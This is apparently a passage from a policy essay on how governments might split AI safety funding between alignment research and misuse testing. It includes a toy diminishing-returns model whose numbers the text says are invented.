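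The label may not have been necessary for survival either. The British institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024 with "safety" still in its name. Its American counterpart came close to major cuts but survived a change of president with a new name and a narrower brief. The label was probably more useful to the American institute than to the British one.

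Governments can also justify funding alignment research on economic grounds. The UK government said at the fund's launch that lack of trust is one of the largest barriers to using AI, and that solving alignment would remove it. The Federation of American Scientists' memo makes a similar argument by comparing AI to nuclear power, whose development suffered after the Three Mile Island accident. The economic justification doesn't depend on there being an adversary, but it could tempt ministers to favour research that helps sell current products.

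### How to spend an extra £10 million

With an extra £10 million, a government could employ 38 misuse testers for a year, at the Institute for Progress's estimate of about $350,000 a year per technical employee, or fund 22 alignment research grants of the Alignment Project's average size. The better choice depends on how much others already spend on each and how quickly the benefit of extra money falls.

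A simple model shows how. All the numbers in it are invented. The value of the next pound in each field is

w / S^r

where w is how much the field matters, S is what everyone together already spends on it in millions of pounds, and r is how fast returns fall. If r is 1, doubling the spending halves the value of the next pound. If r is 0.5, spending has to quadruple before the value halves, and if r is 2, doubling the spending cuts the value to a quarter.

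Suppose misuse matters twice as much as alignment (w = 2 against w = 1) and others already spend £40 million on misuse tests. The government should give each pound to the field where it adds more value, given what has already been spent. The table shows how much of the £10 million should then go to alignment.

| Others' spending on alignment | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 million | £2 million | £10 million | £10 million |
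| £20 million | £0 | £3.3 million | £9 million |
| £30 million | £0 | £0 | £3.1 million |

In the middle column, where the government thinks misuse matters twice as much as alignment, alignment gets all the money when others spend £10 million on it and none when they spend £30 million. If others kept spending £10 million, the government would have to decide that misuse mattered five times as much before it gave alignment nothing.

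This kind of change can happen quickly, as it did with Resolution's first grant in 2026. A ministry that set its alignment budget a year earlier would have planned for a field without that money. But the grant doesn't cover everything. If a private funder pays for automated research and nobody pays for new academics, the government should treat those as two fields with different values of S.

The model also shows a tension in the case for alignment funding. Supporters often say that alignment deserves money because so few others fund it, which is a strong argument only if returns fall quickly as spending grows. UK AISI's alignment team also says that ten times as many theorists could work on existing problems, which suggests that returns fall slowly. If they do, governments can keep funding alignment after private donors arrive, but they have to argue that the research itself is worth more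 than another round of tests, rather than rely mainly on how little others spend.
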